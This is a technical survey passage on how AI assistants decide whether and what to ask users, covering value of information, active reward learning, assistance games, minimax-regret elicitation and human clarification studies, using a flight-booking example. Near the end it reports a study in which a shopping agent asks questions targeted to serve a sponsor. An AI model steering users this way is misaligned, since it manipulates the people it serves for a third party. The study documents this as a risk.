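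The agent must also expect to interpret the answer correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who learns the right lesson from an experiment and then picks the worst act available. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Pettigrew notes that the result differs under some other theories of choice, including Lara Buchak's, which weighs outcomes by risk.

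### When the answer may be wrong

A more common failure is to trust an answer too much. Alice may misread the question or answer without thinking. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a reply of "fast" raises the probability of her stated weights to only 90%. The $9 flight is still best, but its expected score is −24.4. After a reply of "cheap", the $1 flight is still best and has the same expected score. The value of asking falls from 17 to 10.6.

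| Wrong answers | Best flight after "fast" | Best flight after "cheap" | Value if the assistant allows for errors | Value if it believes every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9 | $1 | 17 | 17 |
| 10% | $9 | $1 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 20% | $6 | $2 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 30% | $6 | $2 | 3.1 | −2.2 |
| 45% | $2 | $2 | 0 | −11.8 |

With an error rate of 20%, the assistant should now move only part of the way toward what Alice's answer recommends, to the $6 flight or the $2 flight. Above about 41%, no single answer would change the booking, so the question is worthless.

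The last column is for an assistant that always books the extreme flight matching Alice's answer. Once more than about 27% of her answers are wrong, it does worse than if it had never asked, even if asking carries no penalty. This does not contradict the theorem, because the assistant is using a false model of how Alice answers. An agent that overestimates its user's reliability will also overestimate the value of asking, and will ask too often.

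### Why uncertainty is the wrong trigger

A threshold on uncertainty, like the one in CAPTURE, does not account for what the agent would do with the answer. The table gives the value of a perfectly reliable answer for different beliefs.

| Probability of the stated reward | Best silent choice | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 flight | 6.4 |
| 30% | $2 flight | 12.2 |
| 50% | $2 flight | 17 |
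| 59% | $2 or $6 flight | 19.1 |
| 70% | $6 flight | 15.6 |
| 90% | $9 flight | 6.4 |

The assistant is most uncertain at 50%, but the answer is most valuable near 59%, where the $2 and $6 flights have the same poor expected score of about −37. An entropy threshold would treat 30% and 70% alike because the assistant is equally uncertain at both, but a question that lowers the score by 14 is worth asking at 70% but not at 30%.

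The mismatch can be much larger. If one flight is both cheapest and fastest, Alice's answer is worth nothing, no matter how uncertain the assistant is about her weights. With the original four flights, an assistant that is 99% sure of the stated reward should give up at most 0.64 points for an answer. But if a wrong booking could lose 6,400 points instead of 64, the same 1% of doubt would justify giving up as many as 64.

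In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in language-model agents on flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and the game 20 Questions. Confidence thresholds had to be tuned for each task, but agents that weighed the value of an answer against the penalty for asking needed no tuning. These agents matched or beat the best tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty was high.

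### Corrections instead of questions

So far, the assistant's bookings have been final. Now suppose Alice can change a wrong booking for a fee of 5 points. The assistant could book the $9 flight without asking, and half the time she would pay the fee to switch to the $1 flight. The expected fee is 2.5 points, so a question that costs more than this is not worth asking, although the same answer was worth 17 points when bookings were final.

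Being able to correct a booking also changes what the assistant should book. The $2 flight was the best final choice because it limited the damage. As a first attempt, it is worse than either extreme because it is not the best flight in either case. If Alice's stated weights are correct, she loses 5 points by changing it. If her past choices are the better guide, she keeps it and is 5 points worse off than on the $1 flight. A compromise makes sense here only if she would lose more than 34 points by changing a booking.

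Every question takes effort from the user, but a correction is needed only when the agent is wrong, so acting first tends to be better when mistakes are minor or rare. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a language-model assistant. By its calculations, asking often had no advantage over acting and being corrected.

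The calculation assumes that Alice notices every mistake in time to correct it. If she overlooks one wrong booking in ten and flies on the wrong ticket, the expected loss from acting first rises from 2.5 to about 5.5 points. That is more than the 5 points lost by asking, so the question becomes worthwhile. If the ticket is nonrefundable, she cannot correct a wrong booking, and the answer is worth 17 points again.

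### One answer, many decisions

An answer may also help with later decisions. A question that costs 30 is not worth asking for one booking, because the answer is worth only 17. If the same answer settles two such bookings, it is worth 34, so the assistant should ask. If the second trip is uncertain, the assistant should ask if its probability is above about 76%.

An agent that looks only one decision ahead will therefore ask too little. An agent can also go wrong by looking only one answer ahead. Suppose 42% of Alice's answers are wrong and the errors are independent. A single answer never changes the booking, so it is worth nothing. However, two replies of "fast" in a row raise the probability of the stated reward to 66%, enough to make the $6 flight the best choice. Two questions together are worth almost 1 point, but an agent that values each question separately would never ask the first.

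*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies this problem in a setting where every action earns a reward, which counts whether or not the agent sees it. The agent can see the reward for a fixed cost c. The paper calls this a query, although it concerns an action the agent is already taking and is closer to requesting feedback than to asking beforehand. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny, and someone has to decide whether the next evaluation is worth the money.

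In the simplest version, the agent chooses among K options in each of n rounds, and each option has a fixed but unknown average reward. The best plan is to ask all the questions at the start. If the agent doesn't ask in a given round, it learns nothing and faces the same choice in the next round, with fewer rounds left to use an answer. So if asking is not worthwhile now, it will not be worthwhile later.

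Finding the best moment to stop is much harder. The agent has to consider every belief it might come to hold, and when each reward is either 0 or 1, the number of possible beliefs grows as n^(2K) for K options and n rounds. With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10⁴⁸. In the worst case, even the best method's total loss grows as n^(2/3), compared with √n in the ordinary problem, where the agent always sees its reward. The loss grows faster because an agent trying to tell two nearly equal options apart loses the full cost c every time it looks at a reward, while an ordinary agent loses only the small difference between the options each time it tries the worse one.

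Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations it would need before the second-best option could catch up with the best. It then estimates how much it would expect to lose by committing to the current favourite for good. It keeps paying as long as

c × m < α × expected loss from committing now,

where α is a setting that makes it more or less willing to pay. If α is 1, each look costs 2 and about six looks could change its mind, the agent goes on only if it expects to lose more than 12 by stopping. This corrects the mistake of valuing one observation at a time. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the other methods, but it coped better with changes in the cost.

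In tasks with several steps, the agent also has to decide which rewards to ask about. Knowing the reward of an unavoidable state, like the opening position in chess, cannot change what the agent does. Krueger and colleagues tested methods that estimate the value of information separately for each state and action. These methods did well in an environment with many unavoidable states. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they queried too often and did worse than methods that simulated how often it was best to query each state. When the query cost was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues do not regard these small tests as a rigorous comparison.

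### Searching for the long-run value

Schulze and Evans explain why standard methods of exploration fail when an agent must pay to see rewards. In one such method, optimism, the agent assumes that unfamiliar actions are good until experience shows otherwise. In another, Thompson sampling, it draws one plausible reward function from its belief and acts as if that function were true. With either method, the agent plans as though it already knew the rewards, so it has no reason to pay to see them and never learns what they are.

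An alternative is a tree search, in which the agent simulates many possible futures, including ones where it accepts a penalty to make an observation and uses what it learns. Given unlimited simulations, this leads to the best possible plan. With a realistic number, an existing search method called BAMCP almost never requested observations. An observation is valuable only if the agent acts on it afterwards, and the simulated agents often behaved too randomly to do so. Observations therefore seemed not to be worth the penalty, so the real agent did not request them and had nothing to learn from.

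Schulze and Evans made two changes in their version, BAMCP++. The simulated agent learns from its observations during each simulation, and the search averages several simulations before it compares querying with not querying. With two options that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ was close to optimal in tests of more than 15 rounds. In a 15-round test, though, it underrated the first observation even with 100,000 simulations, because querying was worthwhile only if the agent made almost no mistakes afterwards.

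They then compared it with the mind-changing cost heuristic and with a simple rule of observing the reward the first N times each action is taken. Some tests used small random environments, and others had a single fork at the start or the end. When the fork is at the end, only the rewards there are worth observing, but when it is at the start, every later reward matters because each belongs to one branch or the other.

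| Test | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost heuristic | First N observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, five steps, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, five steps, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, five steps, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

These are average total rewards after subtracting the query costs. The tree search won on the random environments and on all the forks with 30 episodes, but the simple rule won on all the forks with 50. In the longest test, the tree search had to plan 250 steps ahead with the same number of simulations as in the short ones. Indiscriminate early queries also did less harm when the agent had more time to use the information. The simple rule benefited from having N tuned on environments whose rewards were about equally noisy. It would waste queries in a task where some rewards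 needed two observations and others needed two hundred.

An agent can sometimes avoid the full search by using the structure of its task. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job* (2025) uses fast approximation algorithms to plan a robot's requests to a person over a long collaboration. The method's interaction cost was 12–20% lower than the best alternative's in simulation and 23% lower with a physical robot at a conveyor.

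### Saving a question for later

The agent may also do better by postponing a question. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Alice's trip will be cancelled, and the assistant loses 10 points by asking her about flights. If it asks today, it loses the 10 points either way, and the answer has a 60% chance of being worth 17 points, so the expected gain is 0.2. If it waits until the trip is confirmed and the same flights are still available, it loses the 10 points only when it needs the answer, and the expected gain is 4.2.

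An agent can make such a plan only if it considers its questions and its other actions together. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares two designs. In reward learning, one part of the system works out what the person wants and passes its conclusion, which may still be uncertain, to another part that acts on it. In assistance, a single system does both. It assumes the person has a reward function it cannot observe, tries to maximize that reward, and treats a question as one more action that might help.

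In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for another Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot is uncertain whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A reward-learning robot can't form this plan, because the part that chooses its actions doesn't take into account that it will get an answer later. The cautious kitchen agent of Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the dough and then stopped, but it didn't plan to ask a question.

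The second advantage is that the assistive robot asks only what it needs to know. A robot that first learns the whole reward function might ask Alice what time she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint the house and where she would hide if aliens invaded. To see that most of these questions can wait, the robot has to predict what it will do, and in the reward-learning design that information is in the part that acts, not the part that learns. Alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting does not help if neither part has access to the other's plans.

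The assistive robot can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice getting out the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl while she is still collecting them. A reward-learning robot might watch her bake a whole pie and help only with the next. The two designs are equivalent when all communication comes before any action, so reward learning is a special case of assistance.

These are the advantages of an ideal agent. Shah said that the paper asks whether the mathematically optimal behaviour is what people want, and leaves open how to compute it. The agent would have to track how likely each possible reward function is, and plan for how each answer would change those probabilities. Krueger and colleagues met the same obstacle with only a few options. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers had explored such problems, known as assistance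 games, only in simple settings, and developed a method for more complex ones. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

### How people decide whether to ask

People also have to choose between asking and acting when someone gives them an ambiguous request. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are uncertain, and whether it matters how much could be lost by acting without an answer. The participants played the helper, so the results are relevant to an assistant.

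In the first experiment, 125 people read short scenes. In one, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. In some versions, the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and in others the customer was almost certain to want one particular type. Participants could list all the drinks, only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or they could ask what the customer wanted.

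With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they did not know the customer's taste (a difference of 1.58 in log-odds, with a 95% credible interval from 0.75 to 2.48). With four drinks, not knowing the customer's taste made no clear difference to how often they asked (−0.21, from −0.99 to 0.58), and they read out the whole list instead. Participants apparently found a question worth asking only when the safe alternative of reading out the list was tedious.

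Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much the helper's best action would lose on average compared with acting on full information. It is equal to the value of a perfect answer. In their model, a correct partial list is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the full list is worth a little less than 1 because it takes effort. The probability of asking is

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(expected regret − c))),

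where c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ measures how sharply their behaviour changes around that point. The best fit had c = 0.18 and τ = 3.6. Putting the average fitted values into the formula gives the following.

| Drinks | Customer's taste | Best action without asking | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Unknown | List all | 0.32 | 62% |
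| Eight | Almost certain | List the likelier half | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four | Unknown | List all | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four | Almost certain | List all | 0.11 | 44% |

With four drinks, listing everything is best in either case, so uncertainty about the customer has no effect. Versions of the model that left out either the uncertainty or the effort fitted the data significantly worse. The full model predicted how often people asked, but not some of their other behavior, such as why participants who gave a partial list tended to choose the category mentioned last.

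The second experiment used requests for action, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet is harmless, but in another scene the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The 118 participants in the analysis rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to act, to ask which one was meant, or to respond in some other way.

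The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two possible actions instead of one, but did not rise further when there were three. The rating for acting at once fell by about 26 points and then by another 8. The rating for asking was only 4.5 points higher when a mistake was serious, with a credible interval that almost reached zero (0.4 to 8.5). Tsvilodub and colleagues expected uncertainty to matter most when mistakes were serious. The first experiment supports this, but the second gives little sign of it, since going from one possible action to two raised the rating for asking by 21 points when a mistake was serious and by 19 when it was not.

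So people seem to ask as soon as a request is ambiguous, and adjust only slightly for the stakes. That may be reasonable when a question takes two seconds, as it does in a kitchen. Neither experiment varied how much trouble it was to ask, so we can't tell from them how people would behave if a question caused a long delay or made them look incompetent to their boss. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the first experiment, where every option was something to say and longer answers took more effort. They point out that there is no obvious common scale for comparing a minute wasted on a long answer with a door broken down by mistake.

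## Choosing which question to ask

Suppose Alice is willing to answer one question. The assistant can ask the one that teaches it the most about her reward function, or the one that best limits how much she could lose on the booking. These are often the same question, but they can be very different.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the reward. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) writes it as the difference between two uncertainties:

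Information gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, measured here in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when she answers, averaged over the reward functions she might have. A question scores high when the person finds it easy to answer but the agent cannot predict her answer.

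Suppose the assistant gives each of Alice's two reward functions a probability of 50%. It could ask her to choose between the $1 and $9 flights, or between two identical $2 flights. It cannot predict either answer, so the first term is 1 bit for both questions. But Alice would choose between the identical flights at random, so her answer would provide no information. With β = 0.1, she would almost never make a mistake when choosing between the $1 and $9 flights, and that question gains 0.98 bits. An older rule called volume removal scores the two questions equally because it depends only on the agent's uncertainty about the answer. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), this rule produced pairs of robot movements that were almost indistinguishable.

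Like CAPTURE's entropy threshold, information gain does not account for the stakes. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of Alice's stated weights but has no idea whether she likes window or aisle seats, which the airline assigns at random. If she answers accurately, asking about seats gains 1 bit of information but cannot improve the booking. Asking about her two reward functions gains only 0.47 bits, but the answer is worth 6.4 points.

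### Choosing between candidate reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues extend inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the original setting. Their agent uses information gain to choose a series of smaller questions instead of asking for one complete reward function.

Their example is also about an Alice who books flights. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). She first gives the agent a weight of −1 on price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a weight of −5 on stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about red-eyes because the agent never wrongly chose one. On the next trip, it books a cheap red-eye that she would have paid to avoid.

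Inverse reward design cannot correct this by itself. Her final reward function shows that the nonstop flight was the best one available, but not how she would rank the others. The agent therefore offers her two reward functions that ignore stops. One leads to the $6 red-eye and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, so the agent learns that she would rather pay $2 more than take a red-eye.

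Asking a designer to compare inferior options can reveal much more than asking for the best one. If the agent asks a perfectly rational designer to pick her favourite of five candidate reward functions, she can give only five different answers, however often it asks. If it asks her to compare the candidates in pairs, it can learn her complete ranking, which is one of 120 possible rankings.

Searching for the best question takes a lot of computation, because a pool of 100 candidates contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each set one candidate at a time, adding whichever gains the most information, which takes at most about 500 evaluations.

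Two reward functions that differ on many features can be hard to compare. In a feature query, the agent fixes most of the weights and the person sets the rest. Alice might move a slider for the red-eye penalty and watch the recommended flight change. She only needs a weight that gives good results for the flights she is looking at, not one that is right for every possible trip.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both types with simulated people who answered 20 queries. In one task, the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10 by 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and others to avoid. They measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments for each task.

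A large query did best at first, since the person could choose a good reward function from 10,000 candidates. After about five queries, small sets of randomly chosen candidates did better. Repeating the large query mostly confirmed which behaviour was best in the training environment, while the small sets made the person compare worse behaviours. Choosing the small sets by information gain helped further, especially in later rounds, when a random question was unlikely to address what was still uncertain. For feature queries, optimizing both which weights the person set and the values of the fixed weights worked best.

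In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent assumed a simple weighted sum. It became confident but still had high regret in new environments, so low uncertainty can be a misleading sign of good performance. When the agent considered a suitable set of possible rewards, it could learn the complicated reward from questions about simple ones.

The simulated people answered large queries as reliably as small ones, but real people may not, and Mindermann and colleagues left user studies for future work. Their agent also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as the lava in Lavaland.

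### Minimax regret

An agent with the second aim asks how much the person could lose if it acted now. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define this in three steps. For a one-step choice such as a flight, they are:

R(a, r) = max r(b) − r(a), over all options b

MR(a) = max R(a, r), over all rewards r that are still possible

MMR = min MR(a), over all options a

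R is the regret of option a if the true reward is r. MR is the largest regret the option could have. The agent picks the option with the smallest MR, and that value is the minimax regret, MMR.

Suppose Alice's true weights could be anything from (−1, −9) to (−9, −1), with the two numbers adding up to −10. The assistant can ask her whether an hour is worth more to her than a dollar.

| Flight | Largest regret before asking | If an hour is worth more than $1 | If an hour is worth less than $1 |
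|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 64 | 64 | 15 |
| $2, 5 hours | 29 | 29 | 5 |
| $6, 2 hours | 38 | 6 | 38 |
| $9, 1 hour | 64 | 15 | 64 |

Without an answer, the assistant should book the $2 flight, which could be 29 points worse than the best one. If Alice says yes, it should book the $6 flight, and if she says no, the $2 flight. After either answer, the flight it books is at most 6 points worse than the best one, although the assistant still doesn't know her exact weights.

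Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which helps when the agent has no good basis for them. It therefore also counts unlikely rewards as much as likely ones. An assistant that is 99% sure of Alice's stated weights still faces a minimax regret of 29, even though it expects to gain only 0.64 points from a perfect answer.

Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least b. They set b at the midpoint of that reward's range, so either answer halves the range. If every value in the ranges is equally likely, each question gains exactly 1 bit, so the agent can't use information gain to choose between them. It can still compare them by how much they reduce regret, because some rewards never affect the plan.

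The researchers compared two rules for choosing the next question. One always asks about the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often a plan would collect that reward. It calculates this for the agent's current plan and for the rival plan that would make the agent regret its choice most, then asks about the reward with the highest result.

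In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second rule led to a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. Proving the policy optimal took more questions, but fewer than 100 on average. The agent never asked about most of the rewards, and asked up to eight times about a few important ones. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. The widest-range rule reduced this to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

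A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. After 200 questions, regret was close to zero and the agent had asked about only 12% of the combinations. An agent that planned for the lowest possible score instead of the largest regret asked about 68%.

The simulated users in these tests never made mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for future work. As in repeated IRL, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward, and the actual outcome can then be worse than the calculated worst case.

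### Gaining information about regret

An agent can also use information gain to learn about regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses the situations in which an expert will give demonstrations. For every state, the agent considers whether its planned action is correct, approximately correct or wrong compared with each alternative. It then asks for the demonstration from which it expects to learn the most about these labels. Once it knows that one action is better than another, it doesn't need to learn exactly how much better.

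Experiments compared the regret-based method with one that seeks information about the reward itself, using 16 random versions of each test environment. In a 10 by 10 grid with only two possible starting points, much of the grid was irrelevant. There, the regret-based method, weighted by how often the agent would visit each state, reached zero regret within 50 queries, while the reward-based method lagged behind. In an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two methods performed about equally. The choice of method therefore matters most when the agent will use only a small part of what it could learn.

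With a third method, the agent asked for demonstrations wherever the expert's next action was hardest to predict. This method failed completely in a grid with a "jail" that nobody could leave. All actions in the jail were equally good, so the expert chose at random, as Alice might between two identical flights, and the agent kept asking about the jail without learning anything.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations the unweighted regret-based method needs. It is the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert, but it is very loose. For 100 states, five actions and a 10% allowed chance of failure, the bound exceeds ten billion demonstrations.

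### Asking about side effects

A robot can often reach its goal in several ways that change different things along the way. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, show how it can choose what to ask permission for. They sort the features of the environment into three groups:

- free features, which the robot knows it may change
- locked features, which it knows it must not change
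- unknown features, about which the person has said nothing

The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise. It looks for the best plan that never changes a locked or unknown feature, and asks questions only to find a better plan.

In the house example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and would make it dirty. The robot could instead go through an open door, move box 1 or box 2 out of the way, and open door 2. It could also walk around the boxes and open door 2. The house also has a third box and a third door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move any of the boxes, or open either closed door.

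To find out which of these features matter, the robot first plans as if all of them were free. It would cross the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans again with the carpet locked, which makes box 1 and door 2 relevant. Locking the carpet and box 1 makes box 2 relevant. The robot continues until no new features appear. Box 3 and door 3 are irrelevant because no answer would lead to a plan that changes them. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot can skip 11 of them because it has already found the best plan for each.

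The robot may interrupt the person once, with a question about at most k features. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best safe plan after it asks about the set Q, if C is the set of features that it really may change. The maximum regret of the question is

MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum covers every other question Q′ of the same size and every possible C. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR(Q). This definition compares a question with other questions, so it does not penalize one for failing to reveal what no question of that length could.

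To put numbers on the house, suppose the robot needs 10 steps over the carpet, 13 if it moves box 1, 14 if it moves box 2, and 16 if it walks around them. The last three routes all require door 2. Suppose also that a 30-step detour changes nothing. For k = 2, the possible questions are:

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Steps lost compared with the best other question |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Carpet locked, box 1 and door 2 free | 16 − 13 = 3 |
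| Carpet and either box | Carpet locked, box 1 and door 2 free | 30 − 13 = 17 |
| Door 2 and either box | Only the carpet free | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Both boxes | Only the carpet free | 30 − 10 = 20 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. Permission to move a box is useless if the robot cannot open the door behind it. If it could ask about only one feature, it should choose the carpet, because its maximum regret would then be 14 steps, compared with 20 if it asked about door 2.

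Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 random 6 by 6 grids with ten carpets each. The algorithm always found the question with the smallest maximum regret, and took much less time than checking every possible question. A greedy method that built up the question from one promising plan at a time did nearly as well for short questions. The gap between the two was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about almost everything, even random questions worked well.

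A poor question wastes the person's time but does not make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only features known to be free to change. This safety depends on correct answers and a complete list of features. The method also assumes that permission to change one feature is no evidence about another, though a person who lets the robot move one box of books would probably let it move the next.

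### When the robot knows no safe plan

The 2018 method starts from a plan that is already safe. Without the invented detour, the robot has no such plan, because every route in the house changes something it isn't sure it may change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) lets the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. The robot chooses its questions using the probability that each feature is free, and tries to ask as few as possible.

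A plan is safe once the robot knows that every feature the plan changes is free. No safe plan exists if every plan changes at least one locked feature. A good question helps the robot reach one of these conclusions.

In their example, two routes cross the same rug and then go through different doors. The rug has a 50% chance of being free, and each door has a 60% chance. A robot that picks the route most likely to be possible, and starts with the feature on it most likely to be free, will ask about a door first and need 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the rug first reduces the average to 1.7. If the rug is locked, neither route is possible and the robot can stop after one question. If the rug is free, the robot only needs to find one free door.

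The robot can find this order with a simple score. It lists the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked. Here, these are the rug alone and the two doors together. Its score for each feature is

P(free) × share of blocking sets it would remove + P(locked) × share of routes it would rule out.

The rug scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each door scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5.

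The score can lead to a poor choice of question when one conclusion is much more likely than the other. If the rug is free with a probability of 90% and each door with a probability of 10%, the score still puts the rug first, which leads to 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the doors takes 2.09, because both are probably locked. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a second score that also includes the probability that a safe plan exists. In 200 random grids for each setting, using either score required close to the minimum number of questions, and the second came slightly closer. With 14 carpets, finding the best question took about 41 seconds each time, far longer than calculating either score.

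### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

The form of a question affects both how much the person can tell the agent and how reliable the answer is. A demonstration contains many decisions, but people often struggle to control a robot well. A comparison is easier to make accurately, but it provides at most 1 bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in a system called DemPref, which starts with demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward function and then uses comparisons to refine it.

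They tested this order on simulated driving, a lunar landing and a robot arm reaching for a target. With one demonstration, ten comparisons gave estimates as accurate as those from 30, 35 and 20 comparisons, respectively, without a demonstration. But using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the arm task, where good demonstrations were hardest to give.

DemPref can also keep the demonstration as an option in later questions. The person ranks it alongside two new movements, and the favourite goes into the next question. If both new movements are bad, the person still has something reasonable to choose. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. Ranking three options gave the system about as much information as picking the best of five.

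Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task (p = 0.02) and preferred its training method, but they did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and one participant could not tell what the comparisons were about. DemPref chose the comparisons by volume removal. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), used information gain instead.

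*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with misleading demonstrations. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it gets to people. DemPref would then start its comparisons with a wrong estimate of how much distance from people matters. Merker and colleagues' robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance from people, and asks about that distance instead. In simulation, this improved performance by 13.0% after five questions, averaged over 20 cases.

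They also had the robot explain which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the explanations improved learning and made the questions easier to answer. The researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature on its own.

An agent can also choose the form of each question as it goes. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes an agent that weighs how informative each form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to reply. In simulations, corrections taught the robot fastest but required constant supervision. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better than the reverse order when the robot pushed a box, but worse when it had to avoid breaking vases.

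### Asking about a conflict

Alice's two reward functions conflict over how she trades money against time, so the assistant has no reason to ask about features they treat alike. If both lead to a refundable ticket, a question about refunds will not settle the conflict. The assistant also needs to show what each reward function would mean today, because "Do you care more about time or money?" is hard to answer without prices. It could ask, "You asked for the shortest flight, but you usually book cheap ones. Do you want the one-hour flight for $9 or the nine-hour flight for $1?"

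This version names both readings and their consequences, but it forces Alice to choose between extremes. If her true weights are (−5, −5), both extreme flights score −50, so either one loses her 15 points compared with the $2 flight, which scores −35. Since the extremes score the same, she picks between them at random. If the assistant considers only its two original reward functions, it then wrongly becomes about 99.8% sure of one of them.

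With four flights, the assistant can simply list them all. With a hundred, it can leave out any that would not be best under some plausible tradeoff, as the robot in the house leaves out box 3. It could also let Alice set the tradeoff herself, as in a feature query, by asking how much she would pay to save an hour. She doesn't need to be precise:

| Alice would pay, per hour saved | Best flight |
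|---|---|
| Less than $0.25 | $1, 9 hours |
| $0.25 to $1.33 | $2, 5 hours |
| $1.33 to $3 | $6, 2 hours |
| More than $3 | $9, 1 hour |

The question should direct her attention to price and time together. In some of Merker and colleagues' simulations, explanations that focused the person on a single feature helped at first but later made the results worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One of their participants was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally.

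An agent can also bias the outcome by choosing which question to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping agent on 40 cases, with honest answers. The agent could keep worst-case regret to at most 0.05 in 34 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 after a question targeted to serve a sponsor. A neutral follow-up question removed almost all of the harm but required a second interruption in 60% of the targeted cases.

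Finally, Alice needs a way to reject all the options. The flight that lands near her mother's house would never be on the assistant's list, so she can ask for it only if the question allows an answer the assistant did not list.

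## What the person's answer can and cannot settle

The value-of-information calculation treats Alice's answer as a report, perhaps an inaccurate one, about a reward function she already has. The argument for asking her therefore depends on five premises:

1. Alice has a preference about the choice.
2. She knows what it is.
3. Her answer conveys it.
4. The question does not change it.
5. It still holds when the assistant uses the answer.

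The earlier allowance for wrong answers covers only cases where Alice's answer doesn't convey her preference. It doesn't help if she has no preference yet, or if she sincerely reports one that she will soon regret.

### Partial preferences

Suppose Alice likes to save time on work trips and money on holidays. She now has a conference followed by a weekend at the beach, and the assistant asks which flight she wants. Both of her preferences are clear, but neither covers a trip that combines work and holiday, so she may have no preference about this flight to report.

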